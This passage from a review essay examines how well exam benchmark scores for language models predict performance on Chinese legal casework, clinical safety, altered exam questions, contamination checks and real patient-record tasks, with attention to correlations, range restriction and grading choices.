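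The casework is based on 56 Chinese judgments with the names removed, which practising lawyers reviewed. Han and colleagues split the judgments into 138 legal issues and wrote 276 prompts, two for each issue. One prompt asks the model to defend the court's treatment of the issue, and the other asks it to attack that treatment. The model gets a summary of the facts and may not search for anything. It writes one paragraph on the facts and the dispute, then another arguing the assigned side, for which it must choose the legal authorities itself. Because the model has to argue both sides of every issue, it can't do well just by guessing how the court ruled.

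GPT-5.5 graded the answers. It marked each exam answer from 0 to 4 against a reference answer. A 4 means that the answer covers the decisive points and reaches a compatible conclusion, and a 2 means that it contains relevant law but applies it incompletely. Each casework answer got three marks from 0 to 4:

- Citation relevance is whether the cited law bears on the issue and the answer explains what it supports.
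- Constraint extraction is whether the answer keeps to the assigned side, the given facts and the instructions.
- Argument validity is whether the conclusion follows from the law and the facts.

The casework score is the average of the three, and Han and colleagues multiplied everything by 25 to get scores out of 100.

One prompt comes from a medical malpractice suit in which the court refused to order a second expert appraisal, and the model has to defend the refusal. Qwen3 235B cited suitable law and argued reasonably, but it also wrote that the first experts had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms, which was not in the prompt. A partner skimming the answer might well have approved it. It scored 4 for citation relevance, 3 for argument validity and 1 for constraint extraction.

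The models averaged 72.6 on the exam and 73.0 on the casework, but the size of this gap depends on how strictly the grader marks. Han and colleagues tried three versions of their marking scheme on the same 200 answers and got averages of 76.8, 56.3 and 71.3. They kept the third because the first gave strong models close to full marks and the second penalized ordinary omissions too heavily. With the second version, they could have reported a large gap between exam and casework scores.

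Correlations depend less on strictness. Across the 28 models, the Spearman rank correlation between exam and casework scores is 0.708. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, is 0.817. To estimate how much these figures might be due to chance, Han and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 28 models at random from the original 28, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlations, repeating this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.56 to 0.93 for Pearson and from 0.40 to 0.89 for Spearman. The Spearman range is so wide that the exam could be either a poor guide to casework or an excellent one. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, since the method treats the six Qwen models as unrelated.

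The American questions predicted work on Chinese cases about as well as the Chinese questions did (Pearson correlations of 0.82 and 0.79). This resembles the GSM8K result, although there were also far more American questions, which makes those scores less noisy. Han and colleagues also found public scores for 14 of the models on C-Eval, a Chinese exam covering many subjects. Those scores had a rank correlation of 0.07 with a version of the casework, compared with 0.56 for the Chinese law questions. So legal content may matter, but 14 loosely matched models are weak evidence.

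Citation relevance had the lowest average of the three casework marks, at 66.9, against 72.6 for argument validity and 79.3 for constraint extraction. It was below argument validity in all seven areas of law. In one contract case, Command R+ relied on generic or outdated authority and made up a precondition about after-sales service. The gap between argument and citation is 5.7 points in the automatic grades, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 6.8. Two lawyers who graded ten of the prompts found a similar gap of 5.1 points, but the interval is −0.9 to 11.1 because there were so few prompts. A law firm's research tool would normally search a database, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The prompts also differ from a case file because someone has already picked out the issue and the relevant facts.

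Some pairs of models come close to the benchmark twins that Mansouri and Arai describe. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exam, but Grok 4.5 scored 10 points higher on casework and 15 points higher on citation relevance. DeepSeek R1 scored 5.7 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the exam but slightly lower on casework.

### The correlation among the best exam scorers

A law firm is unlikely to consider all 28 models. It would probably rule out LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored 45.6 on the exam and 31.6 on the cases. Han and colleagues publish every model's scores, which makes it possible to recalculate the correlation for the stronger models alone. The rest of this part uses their figures, but the calculations are not theirs.

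Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where *x* is a model's exam score, *y* is its casework score and the bars mark averages. For all 28 models this comes to 2,398/√(2,461 × 3,498), or 0.82, as published. LLaMA is 27.0 points below the average on the exam and 41.4 below it on casework. The product of those two numbers is 1,115, so this one model supplies almost half of the 2,398 in the numerator. Without LLaMA and Command R+, the two lowest exam scorers, the correlation is 0.67.

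These are the eleven models that scored above 75 on the exam:

| Model | Exam | Casework, graded by GPT-5.5 | Casework, graded by lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 88.0 | 92.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.2 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Low | 85.0 | 73.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 82.5 | 82.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Medium | 79.7 | 91.0 | 79.6 |
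| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.6 | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.8 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 70.8 |

Among these eleven, the correlation between the exam and the automatically graded casework is 60/√(209 × 543), or 0.18. The three Gemini models account for much of the drop. They scored about 85 on the exam and 73 on the cases, while GLM-5.3 scored 76 on the exam and 83 on the cases.

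The lawyers' grades give a different picture of individual models, and they cover only ten prompts. But the correlations they produce are similar at first:

| Models included | Exam and GPT-5.5's casework grades | Exam and lawyers' casework grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Without the two weakest | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Eleven best on the exam | 0.18 | 0.45 |

In the published result, GPT-5.5 graded both the exams and the casework, so a bias toward a certain writing style could have caused the correlation between the two sets of scores. The top row shows that the correlation is just as strong when lawyers grade the casework.

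Range restriction explains some of the fall in correlation among the best scorers. The spread of exam scores among the eleven is 48% of the spread among all 28, so the range-restriction formula lowers the correlation from 0.82 to about 0.56. The correlation of 0.45 under the lawyers' grading is fairly close to that, but the 0.18 under automatic grading is well below it. Part of the shortfall comes from starting at 0.82, which depends heavily on two very weak models. Starting from the correlation among the other 26, the formula predicts 0.47.

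Eleven models are too few to show whether anything besides range restriction is involved. The usual 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.47 to 0.70, which includes zero and both predictions. Leaving out only GPT-5.5 High changes the 0.18 to −0.14, and leaving out only DeepSeek R1 changes the correlation with the lawyers' grades from 0.45 to 0.26. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.18 from one of 0.56 would take about forty models of this standard. The eleven do show that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that exam scores will help someone choose among good models. A firm that picked the model with the top exam score would have got the best model by GPT-5.5's grades but the ninth best of the 28 by the lawyers' grades.

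### Exam scores and harmful medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found the same pattern in medicine. Their benchmark uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors wrote to Stanford specialists for advice about a patient. They listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, and 29 doctors rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm it could do. The model writes a plan in its own words, and a grading program built on other models checks which listed actions it includes. A plan loses marks for recommending something dangerous or leaving out something important. Omissions made up 77% of the severe errors.

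The first version of the study covered 31 models and gave each of them three scores. Safety reflects how little harm the plans could do, with severe harm counting most. Completeness is the share of cases in which the plan includes every highly appropriate action. Restraint measures how well a model avoids actions of doubtful value. Wu and colleagues compared each score with five outside benchmarks, and only three of the fifteen correlations were statistically significant:

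- Safety correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.
- Safety correlated at 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.
- Restraint correlated at 0.51 with MedQA.

Scores on MedQA, the medical licensing exam, were not significantly related to Safety, while a science test and a popularity vote were more clearly related to it. No score was significantly related to Completeness. With 31 models or fewer, a real but modest correlation can easily miss significance, so this doesn't show that MedQA is useless as a guide to safety.

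Here too, the correlation with exam scores is separate from how well the models perform. Up to 22% of cases had potential for severe harm, depending on the model. Ten internal medicine doctors took 30 of the cases without AI help. On Safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the doctors, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues revised the analysis with newer models and a new main score. Under this score, a plan gains points for covering appropriate actions, loses points for inappropriate ones, and gets zero if it contains a severe error. They compared the score with six benchmarks and reported R², the share of the variation in clinical scores that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains. They then repeated the comparison with only the top half of the models on each benchmark.

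| | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Overall clinical score, median R² | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Rate of severe errors, median R² | 0.53 | 0.09 |

R² is the square of Pearson's correlation, so the typical correlation falls from about 0.79 to 0.45 for the overall score, and from about 0.73 to 0.30 in absolute value for severe errors. A hospital that wants to avoid severe errors and has already ruled out the weaker half of the market would learn very little more from benchmark scores.

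Range restriction must again explain much of this. If benchmark scores followed a bell curve, the formula would predict an R² in the top half of about 0.37 for the overall score and 0.29 for severe errors. The real figures are lower, possibly because saturation leaves even less spread among the best models than a bell curve would. Wu and colleagues' chart of progress is consistent with this, since the best MedQA scores quickly approached the ceiling while the best NOHARM scores rose only modestly.

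The two versions also show how much a correlation depends on the measure of good work. Their cases come from the same set, but the models, the grading program and the formula for the main score all changed. The typical correlation rose from the low 0.60s (for the few that were significant) to nearly 0.80. Any single figure for how well exams predict clinical safety therefore assumes a particular definition of safety.

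### Smaller comparisons

Studies with ten models or fewer reach widely different results. *FDARxBench* (2026) tests models on documents about generic drugs, and some of its questions require combining several passages. Across ten models, scores on those questions had a correlation of −0.41 with MedQA scores. *FDARxBench* suggests that MedQA rewards memorised knowledge while its own questions require inference from a text. That may be right, and it would fit the low figure for information extraction in Kim and Yoon's table. But the paper also notes that with ten models, a correlation must be about 0.63 or larger in size to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around −0.41 runs from roughly −0.83 to 0.30.

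*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) compares six models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a test that uses real clinical cases, with how capable they seemed to people who evaluated their diagnostic reasoning. The more accurate models generally seemed more capable, and a smoothed curve fitted to the results has an R² of 0.97. That number means little, because a flexible curve can pass close to almost any six points. The study also compares accuracy with people's impressions of the models' ability rather than with a measure of their work.

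A study of small models that a hospital can run on its own computers found a better result for a general exam, on the very kind of task where MedQA did worst. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the models had to pick out specified facts from clinical text. For eight models, the researchers compared accuracy on this task with scores on MMLU, the general multiple-choice test that includes the medical subjects. They used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models:

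$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Eight models make 28 pairs, and the tau of 0.64 means that MMLU ranked 23 of them in the same order as the extraction task and 5 in the opposite order. MMLU did not significantly predict recall, the share of the relevant facts that a model found, and a missed fact is often the more serious mistake in a patient's record. The researchers also gave the models a trial run on the extraction task, scored without human-labelled answers. That trial predicted the final results more strongly and consistently than MMLU did.

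## What happens when exam questions are altered

Correlations show how closely exam scores track casework, but not how a model arrives at its answers. To study that, researchers change the form of the questions while keeping the required medical or legal knowledge the same, then check whether the score drops. A model that chose chlamydia based on the patient's symptoms should still choose it if the options are reordered.

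If a model's score falls when exam questions are altered without being made harder, the model was relying on something besides the knowledge the exam is meant to test. It may have picked up surface patterns, such as how correct options are usually worded, or it may read unusual text badly. Either problem weakens the exam's construct validity, but neither shows that the model would fail at real work, because tasks such as writing a visit note aren't multiple choice.

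Some studies change a fact that should change the answer. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) edits criminal cases so that a different statute applies. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took 40 medical questions with images and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to read.

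### Removing the correct answer

The best-known medical study of this kind is by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", a technique from *None of the Others* (2025). In the example they print, the option they removed was "Reassurance". The same change to the chlamydia question would look like this:

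| Original options | Altered options |
|---|---|
| *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct) | None of the other answers (correct) |
| Lupus | Lupus |
| Tuberculosis | Tuberculosis |
| Syphilis bacterium | Syphilis bacterium |

A clinician checked each altered question, and the test consisted of the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was now correct. Six models answered the original and altered versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

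| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

All six drops are statistically significant. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. For three of the models, the article's text gives different drops from its table, but only the table's figures match the counts of correct answers.

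The models ranked in roughly the same order on the original and altered questions, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 15 points to 41. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied on the original questions and finished 25 points apart on the altered ones.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns and would be unreliable with unfamiliar patients. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi explains that the idea for the study came from earlier tests in which models struggled with administrative and decision-support tasks, perhaps because those tasks can't be solved by pattern matching. The study compared exam questions only with other exam questions, so it didn't test whether pattern matching explains the models' trouble with those tasks.

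### Whether people would also do worse

No people took the altered test, but they would probably have lost marks too. Suppose a student knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the student narrows the options to two and guesses, getting half right, for a score of 80. On the altered test, the student still gets the first 60 right by noticing that the answer is missing. On the other 40, the correct option is gone, so the student picks the remaining plausible one and is wrong every time. The score falls to 60, although the student's knowledge and reasoning haven't changed.

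This kind of drop measures how much of the original score came from educated guessing. This matters because patients don't arrive with a list of options, but it is a less serious criticism than saying the model doesn't reason. Candidates also learn from experience that exams nearly always include the right answer, so "none of the other answers" is a poor guess when they are unsure.

The clinician who checked the 100 altered questions excluded 32 of them. When a question asks for the best next step and that option has been removed, the second-best may be what a sensible doctor would do. Researchers who skip this check will count some sensible answers as mistakes.

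### Newer models

The drops on MedQA have shrunk a great deal. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the correct option in 300 MedQA and 200 MedMCQA questions with one stating that no other answer was correct.

| Model | MedQA original | MedQA altered | MedMCQA original | MedMCQA altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
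| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3% | 92.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

The newer models' scores fall by an average of 6 points on MedQA, compared with 27 for the six older models, but by 20 on MedMCQA. Afrasyab made the test easier by warning the models that the right answer might not be listed, but doesn't report having a clinician check the altered questions. If a third of those questions had no clear answer, as in Bedi and colleagues' sample, all the other options these models chose, on 8–16% of MedQA questions, could be defensible.

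Changing the order of the answer options no longer has much effect on these models, shifting their MedQA accuracy by less than one point. It can still cause errors in weaker models. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) includes an anatomy question on which a medical model correctly chose option B, then chose B again after the right answer had moved to A.

Recognising that a question has no answer is still hard for AI models. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on the 1,373 questions of MetaMedQA, an altered version of MedQA that adds the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to every question. Some questions are malformed, and 100 are about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol got 82.7% right overall, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct answer. Those 162 questions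 account for 148 of its 237 mistakes, and its accuracy on the rest works out at 92.7%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the answer options from medical exam questions. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of practice cases for the US exam), first with the options and then in their own words. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Alaa and colleagues found a smaller drop, 25 points, between MedQA and real patient records, and the larger drop here fits their suspicion that missing options caused much of theirs. But the 31.4-point drop overstates how much the models depend on options. Some questions can't be answered without them, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a molar, and a medically sound answer may differ from the key. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points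 with options and 13.4 without, so multiple-choice scores understate how far small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, trail larger ones.

Models that handle altered exam questions well may not do as well in conversation. Afrasyab also took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would point out that something was missing, or ask about it. Graded by models from other companies, Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer anyway in 8% of conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. This nearly reverses the order on the altered MedQA questions, where Gemini made the fewest mistakes and Opus the most (rank correlation −0.8). With four models, chance alone would produce a correlation that low one time in six, and some of the cut-off messages were still answerable. The result is therefore only weak evidence,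 but it is a reason not to treat an altered exam as a substitute for testing models on the work itself.

### Typing errors and scenery in law questions

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) made 100 English multiple-choice law questions from LEXam harder to read without changing the correct answers. They gave the questions to three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

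In one test, Lou and Shin added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word. One question begins "Dr. Genius estimates the value of a real estate in the canton of Lucerne". The altered version reads "Dd. Genius edtimates the vapue of a real state in rhe canton o Lucerne". They present this as the mildest setting, but about every second word has an error. In another test, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and as many after it, and removed the line breaks so that the layout didn't show where the question began. They also tried putting two sentences about scenery between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

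Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed in every test. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so these ranking changes may well be noise. The models were also small and old by 2026.

Tests of newer models on general benchmarks suggest that irrelevant text now does little harm on average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports the effect of putting thousands of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but it fell on some questions and rose on others. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions with the largest drops, GPT-5.5 lost 10 points and GPT-5.4 lost 26. The affected questions differed between models, so nobody can tell from a question alone whether it is at risk. Someone who gets a worse answer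 to a legal problem isn't helped by the model's better answers to other people's problems. These models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning partly reduced the effect.

Typing errors can still lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard errors reduced GPT-5.4's score in reasoning mode by about 15 points, the largest drop of any leading system in the comparison.

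Lou and Shin's experiment illustrates a broader argument about people who go to court without a lawyer. About three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one such person. Court officials complain that these people's filings leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. In a benchmark question, the writer has already chosen the relevant facts, put them in order and identified the legal issue. Lou and Shin call this work "lawyering", and argue that benchmarks measure an upper bound on a model's performance because somebody has done the lawyering first. Scores could then keep rising without benefiting people who have no lawyer.

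The argument is stronger than the experiment. A benchmark that supplies the relevant facts can't show whether a model would have found them in a tenant's account of an eviction. Adding background detail and typing errors to exam questions is only a mild substitute for such an account, as Lou and Shin admit. Missing facts and mistaken beliefs about the law are more serious problems. Calling benchmark scores an "upper bound" on performance with real users may be too strong, though, because a chatbot can ask the tenant questions and an exam doesn't allow that. Only tests with real users can show how much asking questions helps.

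The answer options on law exams may also hint at which one is correct. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models often scored higher when they saw the options without the question, which knowledge of the law can't explain.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, perhaps with their answers. MedQA and similar benchmarks are public and widely copied online. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over a paper in which general models outscored OpenEvidence, a specialist medical tool, on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, objected that the other models had already seen the questions and answers.

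AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe several methods:

- Give the model the name of a benchmark and the start of a question, and see whether it completes the text word for word.
- Hide one wrong option and ask for it. GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly for 57% of MMLU questions.
- Measure how probable the model finds the benchmark in its published order and in a shuffled order. This requires access to the model's probabilities.

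One way to test whether a model has seen a question before is to show it only the answer options and ask it to write the question. If a model given chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis writes about a man who had unprotected sex in Cancun, the question was almost certainly in its training data. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9%. But most matches were looser than the Cancun example. Accepted reconstructions contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, so some may be good guesses based on distinctive options.

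With the options visible, the models answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. As a rough estimate, if familiarity with the questions accounted for the full 7.4-point difference, it would add about 2 points (0.27 × 7.4) to the total score of the top model, which reconstructed 27% of the questions, and 0.7 points to that of the weakest. The true effect could be smaller, because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. It could also be larger, because a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen. An effect of 2 points is more than enough to reorder the top of the MedQA leaderboard, but too small to make a weak model score like a strong one.

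Recent exams provide a separate check. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models released in 2025 on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese medical licensing exams. The lowest overall score was 95.6%, or about 35 mistakes. If half the questions came from each year, that model would have scored about 91% on the 2025 exam even if all its mistakes were there. The 2025 questions had been public for months at most when the models came out, so long exposure to copies online can't account for a score that high. A more lasting remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark designed so that researchers can regenerate it.

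## Performance on real patient records and clinicians' own questions

Instead of using exam questions, altered or not, other researchers have tested models on text from real patient records and on questions that doctors asked at work. Scores on these tests are usually well below exam scores, but much of the difference comes from how researchers score the tests.

### The "knowledge-practice gap"

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. They classified 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mix of both. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues reported a gap of 39 to 45 points and called exam scores "misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

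The benchmarks' metrics differed too much to combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis, so that gap is not a pooled estimate. Gong and colleagues also say they have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks. The 39- and 45-point figures seem to come from subtracting the lowest practice score (45%) from each end of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score (69%) instead gives a gap of 15 to 21 points.

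The practice range comes from three benchmarks, each with a different top model:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagnosisArena | Diagnoses hard cases from medical journals | o3-mini | 45.8% |
| HealthBench | Replies in simulated health conversations | o3 | 60% |
| MedAgentBench | Carries out tasks in a simulated record system | Claude 3.5 | 69.7% |

Practising doctors averaged 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases, less than half the model's score. This means the model's score is the lowest in the practice range because the cases are hard, not because the model is worse than a doctor.

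Gong and colleagues' sorting is also debatable, because they class a set of Swedish licensing exam questions as a test of practice. The best score they list for HEAD-QA, a set of Spanish licensing questions, is 69.2%, slightly below the best score on MedAgentBench. They also cite a study whose comparison is closer to like-for-like, because it measures diagnostic accuracy in both settings. Models got 82% on written case descriptions and 62.7% when they had to converse with the patient.

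### What a score of 44 means

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from 59 collections of real clinical text in nine languages. Of these, 68 use notes from health records or clinical case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on US licensing exam questions, scored 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE.

It would be easy to conclude that DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the tasks. But the 44.2 is an average of scores on different scales, and the best score that any model reached varies enormously by type of task:

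| Type of task | Best score without examples |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Classifying a text, for example by disease | 70.9 |
| Marking symptoms, diseases and tests in a text | 49.4 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | 48.5 |
| Summarising | 34.7 |
| Extracting events with their timing or severity | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 |
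| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

In a classification task, the model chooses from a short list of labels, and 70.9 is the percentage it got right. Software usually scores free text by its overlap with a reference answer. This can give a good summary a low score, as it can with good legal writing, so a summarisation score of 34.7 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the summaries were bad.

The scores also depend on the prompt. When Wu, Gu and colleagues added five randomly chosen worked examples to it, 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score. The examples probably showed the models what the people who labelled the data wanted, such as whether to mark "severe chest pain" or only "chest pain", rather than teaching them any medicine. A hospital could fix that part of the shortfall with a page of instructions.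 But scores on coding stayed around 15 even with examples.

BRIDGE has no clinician baseline, so we don't know how a doctor would score on it. Wu, Gu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They also kept the original datasets' answer keys without having clinicians recheck them, so models may have lost some points because of errors in the keys.

The ranking of models is as follows, with each score accurate to within about one point:

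| Place | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44.8 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 55.5 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-R1, 44.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53.4 |
| 3 | GPT-4o, 44.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 53.3 |

Without examples, the first three models are effectively tied. All of these models are old now, and the comparison leaves out some of their strongest contemporaries, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

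Models with extra medical training mostly did worse than general models of the same family. For example, MeLLaMA-70B scored 32.3, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1. Wu, Gu and colleagues blame outdated base models, training data with few real records and, for some medical models, too much reliance on sets of medical questions. If they are right, a developer can train a model to do better on exams without making it better at reading records.

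### A task list reviewed by clinicians

Unlike BRIDGE, MedHELM includes an exam, MedQA, among its 37 benchmarks, so it can show directly whether exams rank models correctly. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, the researchers first listed 98 tasks that people do in healthcare. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties rated the list's coverage at 4.2 out of 5 and sent 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 groups, under five headings: decision support, clinical notes, patient communication, research and administration. The benchmarks cover every group, but 15 of the 22 groups have only one benchmark.

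Nine models took all 37. A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with the other models that it won. In this table, all scores are out of 100:

| Model | MedQA | Win rate | Clinical notes | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86 | 66 | 85 | 61 |
| o3-mini | 92 | 66 | 85 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 63 | 82 | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 63 | 83 | 63 |
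| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 | 80 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 43 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 37 | 79 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 30 | 76 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 | 23 | 74 | 57 |

The rank correlation between MedQA scores and win rates is 0.81. MedQA is one of the 37 benchmarks that count towards the win rate, but its inclusion can't raise the correlation much. The correlation is 0.78 for research, 0.76 for clinical notes, 0.75 for patient communication and 0.52 for administration, which includes tasks such as assigning billing codes. These are higher than most of the figures that Kim and Yoon found by pooling many small studies. With nine models, though, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

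As with law exams and harmful medical advice, the correlation is weaker among the strongest models. The three lowest scorers on MedQA also have the three lowest win rates. Among the other six models, which are too few to prove anything, the correlation drops to 0.50, mainly because GPT-4o came second on MedQA but fifth by win rate.

The MedHELM paper is more critical of general benchmarks, citing Gemini 2.0 Flash's fall from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o's from the 80th to the 56th. Much of this could be because the rankings compare different sets of models. Gemini came sixth of nine on MedHELM, which is the 44th percentile however good the nine are, while a general leaderboard ranks dozens of models, many of them weak.

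MedHELM and BRIDGE also rank models differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lowest win rate on MedHELM, but it had the highest score of all 95 models on BRIDGE when the prompt included examples.

### Notes and summaries

Three model judges rated each output on MedHELM's free-text tasks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. They agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. With this grading, DeepSeek R1 scored 85 for clinical notes, compared with 86 on MedQA, so it had almost no level gap. On BRIDGE, no model scored above 34.7 for summarising, so DeepSeek R1 scored at least 57 points lower there than on licensing questions. Note-writing and summarising are similar work, so much of the contrast probably comes from the scoring. Anyone who quotes a level gap for clinical writing should therefore say who or what did the grading.

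Depending on the judge, the separate ratings averaged 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity, 3.9 to 4.4 for accuracy and 3.4 to 3.8 for completeness. The writing was better than the content, and the main weakness was missing information. A busy doctor would find this hard to catch because nothing on the page shows that something was left out. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of treatment plans.

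None of the three ratings measures harm, so a note that leaves out a drug allergy could score as high as one that leaves out last month's cold. Gong and colleagues mention a large evaluation of model-written notes in which a significant share of the invented statements could have affected the patient's care, but they don't give the rate. A hospital would need that rate, which can't be worked out from an average quality score.

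As on MedScribe, models with equal exam scores can differ widely in note-writing. DeepSeek R1 and two Claude models all scored 86 on MedQA, but on one of MedHELM's six note-writing tests, DeepSeek R1 scored 82 and the Claude models scored 71 and 70. GPT-4o had a higher exam score than all three but scored 64 on the same note-writing test.

The models performed very differently on two other tasks that involve reading notes. NoteExtract asks a model to pull specified facts out of a clinical note. Eight of the nine models scored 98 or 99, so this test of practice is as saturated as the exam. Medec asks whether a note contains an error, and the nine models were right 52% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gong and colleagues write that models miss 38% of the significant errors in this kind of test, though doctors find them readily. The models' exam scores, which ranged from 75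 to 92, did not indicate that they would do the first task almost perfectly and the second little better than guessing.

### Diagnosing hospital patients

The best-known study showing that exam success doesn't carry over to patients is now out of date. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and four of its descendants on the records of 2,400 real patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The study used these models because the rules on the data forbade sending it to companies such as OpenAI. Llama 2 and two medical versions of it had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical exams.

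In the simpler version of the test, each model got a patient's whole record at once and named the diagnosis. Four hospital doctors did the same for 80 of the patients and averaged 88.8% correct. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower. One of them, Meditron, kept answering "gallstones" for patients with cholecystitis, without mentioning inflammation.

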